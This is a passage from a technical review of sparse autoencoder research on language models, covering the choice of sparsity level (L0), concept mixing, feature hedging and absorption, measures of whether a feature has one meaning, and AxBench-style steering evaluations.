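The toy models suggest that a feature can mix in many concepts. A direction with 0.9 of its intended concept and 0.1 of each of 19 others also has length one. At a dose of 10, it adds 9 units of the intended concept and one unit of each of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that such a sum may never occur in the model's training data, since no token stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. Negative components may be worse. If the direction contains −0.44 of a concept, the edit subtracts 4.4 units of it even where the concept is absent, and the opposite of a concept's direction need not correspond to anything the model represents.

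Positive mixing may do less harm when two concepts nearly always occur together. In that case, a mixture supplies some of the related activity that Templeton and colleagues suspected their clamps lacked. But it does so in every context, including those where the second concept doesn't belong.

### A measure of mixing from the decoder

In a real model, researchers can't compare features with the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a measure that needs only the decoder directions, the average cosine similarity over all pairs, ignoring sign:

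c_dec = average over all pairs i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

If a low L0 mixes the same common concept into many features, their directions become more alike. Two features that each have a component of 0.44 along the shared concept's direction, and are otherwise at right angles, have a cosine similarity of 0.44², or about 0.19. If one component is positive and the other negative, the cosine similarity is −0.19, so the measure has to use the absolute value.

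c_dec averages over the whole dictionary, unlike μ in the uniqueness bound. In practice it doesn't fall to zero, because random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would give about 0.017 and related concepts may overlap in the model itself. A researcher therefore trains SAEs of the same width at several values of L0 and looks for the value that gives the lowest c_dec.

In the 50-concept model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs also tended to settle near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

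### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, at many values of L0. For comparison, they used sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a property of a text from only a few SAE features. They took more than 100 probing tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

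For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0, which included its lowest point, and rose steeply as L0 fell below that range. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above where the steep rise began, and sparse probing performance also peaked there. At that L0, the average feature fires on 0.6% of tokens. On a later layer of Gemma, c_dec was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

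Many public dictionaries are much sparser. Most of the L0 values that the paper found listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, were below 100. Even the least sparse of the three settings for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, part of Gemma Scope 2, has a target L0 of only 60 to 150. These dictionaries aren't necessarily too sparse, because the best L0 may differ between models, layers and widths, and the paper tested only a few layers of two small models.

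A single L0 can also be too high for some features and too low for others. To check for this, the researchers measured the dot products of training activations with the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. A feature with one meaning should usually give a value near zero, because its concept is absent from most tokens. A feature that mixes several concepts gives more varied values, because any of them may be present. The values were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much closer to zero at 200. At 750 they were closer still, except for a large group of values above 10.

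The researchers suspect that at 750 some features had become cleaner while others had begun to fire too often and mix concepts. L0 can be right overall even when individual features fire at the wrong frequencies. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each feature, which may be why they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

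Having too few features in the dictionary can cause the same kind of mixing as having too few active at once. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect "feature hedging". When two correlated concepts have to share one feature, the SAE gets a lower reconstruction error by mixing them than by representing one and ignoring the other.

One example has a single feature and two concepts at right angles. The first concept occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on another 10%, and the second never occurs alone. If the feature represents only the first concept, the average error is 0.1. The best direction is about 0.96 of the first concept and 0.29 of the second, which lowers the error to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed feature fires on the same inputs as a feature for only the first concept would.

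When the two concepts were independent, the feature did not mix in the second concept. The decoder's offset included the second concept instead, at a strength of 0.2, which equals that concept's frequency. This result supports the explanation above for the sign of the mixing. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the feature included a negative amount of the second concept.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. They also continued training a copy without the added features on the same text. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature's direction should lose that part. They measured how much of the change in the old directions lay along the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected from 64 random directions.

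On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider dictionaries, but it persisted at 65,536 features, the largest width tested. In one case, a new feature responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. Before the new feature was added, steering with the "rel" feature would also have added some of the style-sheet direction.

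L0 had only a minor effect on this measure compared with width. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later paper, because the measure detects mixing that disappears when the dictionary gains features, and mixing caused by a tight limit on active features may remain.

The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on the 50-concept model, in which the 25 most common concepts have a true L0 of 7.6. The features were cleanest and c_dec was lowest near that value, although hedging still caused some mixing. A narrower dictionary should therefore have a lower L0. The Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 173 may be closer to its best value than it seems when compared with 200. But adding features worsens feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does.

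### How well does the argument hold up?

The evidence that a low L0 is harmful is stronger than the evidence for any particular L0. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAEs with a higher L0 also seemed to give better probes on the larger Gemma-2-9B, while width hardly mattered. The paper's main experiments used SAEs with 16,000 to a million features, well above the widths where hedging was strongest.

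Sparse probing, however, does not test the directions that an edit adds. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each feature had the wrong one. The probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because the probe reads only the encoder's output. But on synthetic data, SAEs with more accurate decoder directions tended to score higher on probing, so probing scores are still indirect evidence of decoder accuracy.

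RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether editing features can change one attribute of an entity without affecting others, is more relevant here. Shuffling the decoder lowered the RAVEL score from 0.70 to 0.29. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, reports better RAVEL scores at higher L0, which supports the argument. But it also reports that a lower L0 often makes features easier for people to interpret, and concludes that no single L0 is best for every task. It suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is below the elbow near 200.

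A more realistic synthetic test supports the same conclusion. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies, correlations and a true L0 of 34. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports results on this data for four kinds of SAE, each at an L0 of 20 and of 100. All four recovered the concepts better at 100. The average similarity between true and learned directions rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK SAEs, and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. An L0 nearly three times the true value was less harmful than one about 40% below it, but this comparison can't show whether 34 would have been best.

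The best L0 may differ between kinds of edit. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the same data, at L0s from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the directions generally became slightly more accurate or stayed about the same, while most kinds of SAE became less accurate at detecting when each feature should fire. Plain addition uses only the direction, so it may tolerate a high L0. Clamping and ablation also depend on the activation, so false activations would change the size of the edit. In *SynthSAEBench*, no SAE identified the concepts perfectly at any L0. The best F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples.

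The idea of a correct L0 also depends on the model representing concepts linearly. If it stores some concepts along curves, or if concepts divide into ever finer ones, a token may not have a definite number of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only linear concepts, and reply that SAEs fail even in that favourable case. This defends their claim that a low L0 can cause mixing well, but it doesn't show that a real model has a correct L0.

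Even if there is a single best L0, c_dec often can't locate it precisely. The researchers acknowledge that the minimum of c_dec can be broad, as it was for Gemma, and recommend the metric mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Their method for adjusting L0 automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Other methods haven't settled which L0 to use either. *SoftSAE* (2026) lets the number of active features vary with the input, but the user still has to choose the average. In *ClasSAE* (2026), an SAE design called Top-AFA sets L0 automatically and arrived at about 1,184, while the researchers had set the other designs to about 380.

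In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain the disappointing results of SAE steering on benchmarks such as AxBench, but they didn't steer a model with any of their SAEs. A direct test would compare edits from SAEs that differ only in L0. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained SAEs at six L0 levels, from 50 to 820, that allow such a comparison.

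## How is it shown that a feature has one meaning?

A feature is monosemantic if one coherent concept accounts for nearly all of its activations, including the weak ones. It is difficult to decide what counts as one concept, because any list of unrelated things would qualify if a description could simply join them with "or". The feature for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films has three meanings if concepts are defined by subject, but arguably only one if a string of letters can be a concept. Most studies leave this judgement to human readers or to a language model.

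### Precision, recall and labels

A feature with one meaning can be hard to describe. For example, it might respond to a grammatical position that few readers could name. A feature that covers three subjects can still fit a short label, such as "words containing 'transform'".

Specificity and sensitivity compare a feature with a particular label. A feature is specific if the concept is present whenever the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Statisticians call these precision and recall:

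precision = active tokens that show the concept / all active tokens

recall = active tokens that show the concept / all tokens that show the concept

A monosemantic feature has high precision for some concept, though not necessarily for the one on its label. The definition does not require high recall.

Suppose a feature labelled "legal contracts" fires on 1,000 tokens in a collection of texts. Of these, 950 are about contracts, out of 5,000 such tokens in the whole collection. The feature's precision is 95% (950 / 1,000) and its recall is 19% (950 / 5,000). Someone who reads a sample of its activations will find contracts in about 19 out of 20 and may reasonably conclude that it has one meaning. But ablation acts only where the feature fires, so it misses 4,050 of the 5,000 contract tokens (81%) and alters 50 unrelated ones. If the model still writes fluently about contracts afterwards,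 that is little evidence that the feature is unused, because the edit missed most of the contract tokens.

Low recall matters less when an edit simply adds the feature's direction, because that edit doesn't depend on the feature's activation. Clamping the feature to a high value makes the largest change where the feature failed to fire.

### Reading weak activations as well as strong ones

The simplest check is to read the texts on which a feature fires. Reading only the strongest examples usually makes the feature look more consistent in meaning than it is. Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of varying strength for each of four features and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each text fitted the feature's label. The strongest activations all fitted well, but the fit worsened as activations weakened. For example, weak activations of the transit infrastructure feature included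 mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

Weak activations may fit a feature's label less well than strong ones for several reasons. The model may use a weak activation to represent low confidence, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is less reassuring for ablation. If weak activations are much more common than strong ones, most of the tokens that an ablation changes could be ones that don't fit the label, even if each changes only a little. A researcher can check this by sampling from several bands of activation strength and reporting the precision in each.

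### Automated interpretability scores

Nobody can read examples for every feature in a dictionary of a million. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe the standard automated method, which researchers first applied to neurons in 2023:

1. Collect texts on which the feature fires.
2. Have a language model write a label from some of them.
3. Give the label and some new texts to another language model, which predicts where the feature will fire.
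4. Score the predictions against the feature's real activations.

The score depends on both the feature and the label, so a low score may only mean that the label is poor. Tian and colleagues examined features that had low scores but fired reliably on similar texts. Most seemed interpretable, and the team attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the evaluation.

A feature can also score high despite low recall. Suppose the collection in the contracts example has a million tokens, and the test uses equal numbers of active tokens and randomly chosen inactive ones. A judge that recognises contracts perfectly will classify 95% of the active tokens correctly, and 99.6% of the inactive ones, because only 4,050 of the 999,000 inactive tokens are about contracts. The feature scores 97% although it is inactive on four fifths of the tokens about contracts. To expose these misses, the test has to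 include texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature.

### Words with several meanings

A word with two senses allows a more controlled test, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built such a test, PS-Eval, from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half the pairs and different senses in the rest, such as the space that astronauts walk in and the space between someone's teeth. They then find the feature most active on the word in each sentence. It should be the same feature in both sentences when the senses match and a different one when they don't.

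Public SAEs did not do well, given that chance is 50%. Accuracy was 66% for an SAE on GPT-2 small, 52% for one on Gemma 2 2B and 51% for one on Pythia-70M. In the Gemma SAE, the top feature was the same in 74% of pairs with matching senses. With an accuracy of 52%, this implies that it was also the same in about 70% of pairs with different senses.

This doesn't show that most of the Gemma features have several meanings. A feature that fires on "space" in any sense has one meaning if its concept is the word itself, and other, less active features may represent which sense is meant. The effect of an edit with such a feature could still be hard to predict, since adding its direction might push the model towards writing about astronauts in one context and gaps in another.

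Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. They checked some decoder directions in GPT-2 small by multiplying them by the model's output matrix, which shows the tokens that each direction promotes. For "space" meaning outer space, the promoted tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" meaning a gap between teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated". But where "ball" meant a dance, the top feature mainly promoted endings such as "oons" and "istics", as in "balloons" and "ballistics", so it seems to track spelling. Unlike most measures of monosemanticity, this check examines the direction that an edit adds.

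In the researchers' own SAEs for GPT-2 small, the older ReLU design had a higher F1 score than JumpReLU or TopK, although the newer designs usually reconstruct activations better at the same L0. The TopK SAEs kept 96 to 384 features active per token, so the result may not hold for sparser SAEs.

### Are features more selective than neurons?

A unit may respond to two concepts but much more strongly to one of them, and a test of whether it fires would miss the difference. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore compare the full distributions of a unit's activations on different classes of text. Their five datasets include news articles sorted by topic and words sorted by part of speech. For k classes, let pᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on class i, and let m be the average of the k distributions.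 The unit's separability is

D = √( (H(m) − averageᵢ H(pᵢ)) / log₂ k )

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit's activations have the same distribution in every class, m equals each pᵢ and D is 0. If no two classes share any activation values, D is 1. The concept separability score is the average of D over all units.

The researchers also tested whether higher separability makes a concept easier to suppress. Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target class and reduces the activation by that proportion. For example, if an activation is 75% likely to have come from a sports article, the method reduces it to a quarter of its size. They measure selectivity as the drop in the model's accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Gemma 2 2B.

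| Units | L0 | Separability | Selectivity of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | – | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 116 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 285 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 93 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 197 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

SAE features separate the classes better than neurons do, and suppressing them is more selective. At each width, the sparser SAE had higher separability on all five datasets, but suppressing its features was more selective in only three of the ten comparisons. Part of the gain in separability may come from how the score is calculated. A unit gets the maximum score if all its activations come from one class, which can happen by chance when it fires on only a few texts.

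The advantage of SAE features over neurons also depended on the edit. When Fereidouni and colleagues set the most active units for a class to zero, the edit worked better on SAE features than on neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. In one SAE, zeroing the features for a part of speech lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on that part of speech and by just as much on the others. Many of the strongest features evidently responded to several parts of speech.

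Across both language models in the study, separability correlated with the selectivity of partial suppression at 0.77. The data include the models' own neurons, which tend to be low on both measures, so the correlation may largely reflect the gap between neurons and SAEs. Partial suppression also changes many features at once, so it is unclear whether such a score predicts the effect of steering with a single feature.

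### A similarity score for images

With images, researchers can directly estimate how similar the inputs that activate a feature are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used a separate image model to measure the similarity of every pair of images in a large set. A feature's MonoSemanticity score is the average of these similarities, weighted so that a pair counts more if both images strongly activate the feature.

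A study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions compared the score with human judgement. In each question, participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features, and chose the set that looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This is good evidence that the score measures how alike a feature's strongest images look. The study didn't test images that activate a feature more weakly.

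The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. But this comparison puts the neurons at a disadvantage. The score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so a neuron that is always active gives some weight to nearly every image, and the average similarity is then close to that of random pairs of images.

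Allowing fewer active features raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. The SAE explained 74.9% of the variance with 50 active features and 31.3% with one. Widening the SAE kept improving the best features, but scores across the whole dictionary peaked at four times the layer's width and then fell. The score also tends to be higher for concepts whose examples look alike, so a feature for "danger" that fired on sharks, cliffs and warning signs would score poorly even if it had one meaning.

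### Feature splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, a general feature often divides into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that one Gemma Scope SAE has a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are monosemantic and easy to label. To remove the concept "starts with L", a researcher just has to find and edit both.

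Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature seems intact, even though more specific features activate in its place in some cases. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption by studying the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for SAE features that also identified the letter.

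In an SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, one feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A second feature, which fires on "short" and its variants, was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. However, it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature typically was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating this second feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

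Suppose a researcher ablates the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" to test whether the model uses it for spelling. The ablation has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model spells this word in some other way.

The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with S, so separate features for the two concepts would both have to fire on it. If their directions are at right angles and both concepts have strength 1, the two activations add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single feature whose direction combines the two concepts reconstructs the vector equally well but adds only √2, or about 1.41. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues made one concept occur on 25% of inputs and a second on 5%, always together with the first. The SAE learned a feature for the first concept that switched off whenever the second was present, so it had perfect precision but only 80%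 recall. The other feature fired exactly when the second concept occurred, but its direction contained both concepts, a flaw that a test based only on when the feature fires would miss.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that all the main features for the letter miss. They count a case as absorption if ablating one other feature has a far larger effect than ablating any of the rest, and if that feature's direction overlaps with the probe's. This count is conservative because it leaves out cases where several features together represent the letter or where the main feature fires weakly. The method also doesn't work in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter's information to another token.

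Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the opposite in SAEs with a high L0. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These values are well below the L0 near 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* favours for the same model, but Chanin and colleagues warn against treating them as optimal because the results varied from letter to letter.

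Much of the evidence on absorption still comes from spelling tests. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter tests. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends them to families of related concepts and also measures partial absorption, in which the main feature fires but other features represent part of the concept.

Some researchers use the word for a different effect, in which specific concepts merge into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, where the direction for each member is the shared family direction plus a part of its own with length α. If k members are present, separate features reconstruct the activation exactly and incur a sparsity cost of λk, where λ is the cost of one active feature. A single family feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. It is therefore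 cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two members and approaches 0.5 as the number of members grows. The formula compares only these two options, but a real SAE can mix them. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a family's shared direction made the model more likely to produce the category's name, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Adding a single member's direction had just as large an effect on the category's name. Steering towards "apple" may therefore also promote "fruit".

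### What Matryoshka SAEs change

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls, and each has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma 2 2B with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors:

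L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone.

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input on their own, which removes much of the incentive for absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 features, the SAE had separate features for the two names, and the general feature no longer fired on them. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary would normally have no feature for "Lily", so its error on that name would be larger if the general feature didn't fire. Training therefore keeps the general feature active, and a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both the specific features and a general one without these gaps.

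On the first-letter test for Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

Despite this tenfold difference in absorption, the two kinds of SAE had similar automated interpretability scores. Bussmann and colleagues computed the scores by having a language model predict the activations of 1,000 features from their labels. The result fits the contracts example, in which a feature can score high while missing most of its concept.

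*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs. Other changes to training also reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does so by disrupting patterns of words that occur together. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty meant to make features more consistent across inputs, and reports the lowest absorption of the SAEs it compares, including on a model with 8 billion parameters.

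### Measuring sensitivity without a label

The first-letter test needs a list of correct answers, which most concepts don't have. To avoid needing one, Tian and colleagues collect 15 short texts that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, without giving the model a label for the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

In a test of a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features and an L0 of 107, most features did well, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24), and almost not at all with firing frequency or with a feature's highest cosine similarity to another feature's direction.

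A low result could mean that the new texts were poor imitations. To rule this out, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

Features in wider SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven kinds of SAE in a further test, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a fixed width, sensitivity was slightly higher when L0 was higher. These averages cover only fairly common features that still fire when the text around them is cut short. That filter removed 79% of features at the largest width, so the averages are weak evidence about rare features or those that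 depend on a long context.

Sensitivity in this sense can be high while recall for the label is low. If the "legal contracts" feature responds only to rental agreements, its examples and their imitations will all be rental agreements. The feature might fire on every imitation and still miss 81% of the tokens about contracts. In that case the error is in the label, which is too broad, rather than in the feature. The "starts with S" feature could also score well even though it misses "short", because a model that imitates its examples will seldom write that word.

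### A feature that fires after punctuation

Suppose a feature fires on every token that follows a punctuation mark and on no others. With the right label, its precision and recall are both 100%, so it is monosemantic by the definition above. But the tokens have almost nothing in common, so a reader who saw "The", "but" and "Smith" highlighted might well call the feature polysemantic. A language model might label it "starts of sentences", which would score fairly well because many of the tokens start sentences.

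To choose between the two labels, a researcher needs texts where only one applies. In "Dr. Smith", the name follows a full stop but doesn't start a sentence, so only the punctuation label fits. Only the sentence-start label fits the first word of a document, because no punctuation comes before it. If the feature fires on "Smith" and not on the first word, the punctuation label is better.

The researcher also has to decide whether a comma and a full stop belong to the same concept. Bussmann and colleagues give punctuation as an example of a general concept that a large SAE may split into a feature for each mark. One test would be to ablate the general punctuation feature after commas and after full stops. If the model's predictions change in the same way in both cases, the researcher has a good case for treating the marks as one concept.

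Even then, the label describes the text before the token, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Adding the feature's direction at every token might make the model write as if every word began a new clause, or it might have an effect with no obvious connection to punctuation.

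## Do sparser or more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

If sparsity and single meanings make edits predictable, sparser and more interpretable dictionaries should steer better. Researchers have tested this by steering with features from many dictionaries and comparing the results with each dictionary's L0 or interpretability score. The largest study found a weak link between interpretability and steering performance, which disappeared when the researchers selected features for their effect on the model's output. In a later study, carefully labelled features steered well and L0 made little difference. Both studies used the scoring method from AxBench, an early 2025 benchmark on which SAEs did badly.

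### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from the labels that an automated pipeline had written for the features. They then added the matching feature's decoder direction while the model answered ten everyday instructions. A second language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points:

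- concept (C): how well the answer works in the concept
- instruction (I): how closely the answer relates to the instruction
- fluency (F): how natural the text is

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same scoring, amplified a feature labelled "alcohol" and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added advice to drink responsibly, which received ratings of 2, 2 and 1 and a score of 1.5. When they amplified a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer received 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so it scored 0, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 1.

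The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets for three ratings of 1, and the highest is 2. An average score of 0.2 therefore means that between 10% and 20% of the answers got at least a 1 on all three ratings, and the rest failed on at least one.

Wu and colleagues set the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. For each concept, they tried 14 multiples, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Stronger steering always lowered the instruction rating. In the earlier layers, the concept rating also began to fall once the steering was strong enough.

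### Simple baselines beat the SAEs

The benchmark also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
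| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

For prompting, a language model writes a prompt that tells the model being steered to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Even this simple direction steered better than the SAE features, though far worse than prompting.

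A score of 0.165 means that 8% to 17% of the answers steered with an SAE feature passed on all three points, compared with 45% to 89% for prompting.

The comparison put the SAEs at a disadvantage in one respect. The trained methods learned each concept from 72 texts written to fit a feature's description, and some also used 72 texts without the concept. If the description was wrong, these methods still learned the concept it described, but the SAE feature did not change to match it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor SAE scores.

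They also gave the SAEs the same examples and picked the feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, rather than the feature that came with the label. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A feature can evidently detect a concept well without having a decoder direction that makes the model write about it.

### Ninety dictionaries compared

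*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, studies whole dictionaries. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five architectures and six L0 levels. They used one middle layer each from Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The architectures were ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated, which computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The L0 levels were about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. Every dictionary had 16,384 features, so the average feature fired on 0.3% of tokens at the lowest L0 and 5% at the highest.

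The researchers measured each SAE's interpretability by averaging the standard automated score over 100 randomly chosen features, using 15 excerpts to write each feature's label and 14 to test it. They then steered with the same features, using the labels as target concepts, and took the average AxBench score as the SAE's steering score.

They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of SAEs and asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Leaving ties aside, it is

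τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The interval excludes zero, so the link is probably real. But a τ of 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair was the better one for steering only about 65% of the time.

The correlation was much stronger among the sparsest dictionaries:

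| L0 | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Only the interval at an L0 of 50 clearly excludes zero. It barely overlaps with the interval at 520, so the correlation probably weakens as L0 rises, but the negative values could easily be noise. Each row contains just 15 SAEs, five from each model. If one model has both more interpretable features and better steering than the others, a correlation will appear even if interpretability makes no difference within any model. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four architectures but −0.20 for Gated SAEs, again with wide intervals.

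Two aspects of the set-up complicate the overall correlation of 0.298. Both tests use the same label, so a poor label lowers both scores. This would produce some positive correlation even if a feature's meaning had no bearing on how well it steers. Some labels would also be hard to steer towards, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", a sample label in the first version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*

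The interpretability test also gets harder as L0 rises. Ten of the 14 test excerpts come from random places in the text, and at an L0 of 50 a typical feature would not activate on nearly any of them. At an L0 of 820, if activations were scattered at random, about two thirds of these 21-token excerpts would contain at least one activation. The label then has to account for many more activations, most of them probably weak. This may explain part of the fall in interpretability at high L0.

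### Selecting features by token confidence

Some features have clear labels but hardly affect what the model writes. The researchers suspected that such features were obscuring the link between interpretability and steering, so they looked for a quick way to find the ones with a strong effect. Their measure, token confidence, uses the probability p₁ of the model's most likely next token:

C = −log p₁

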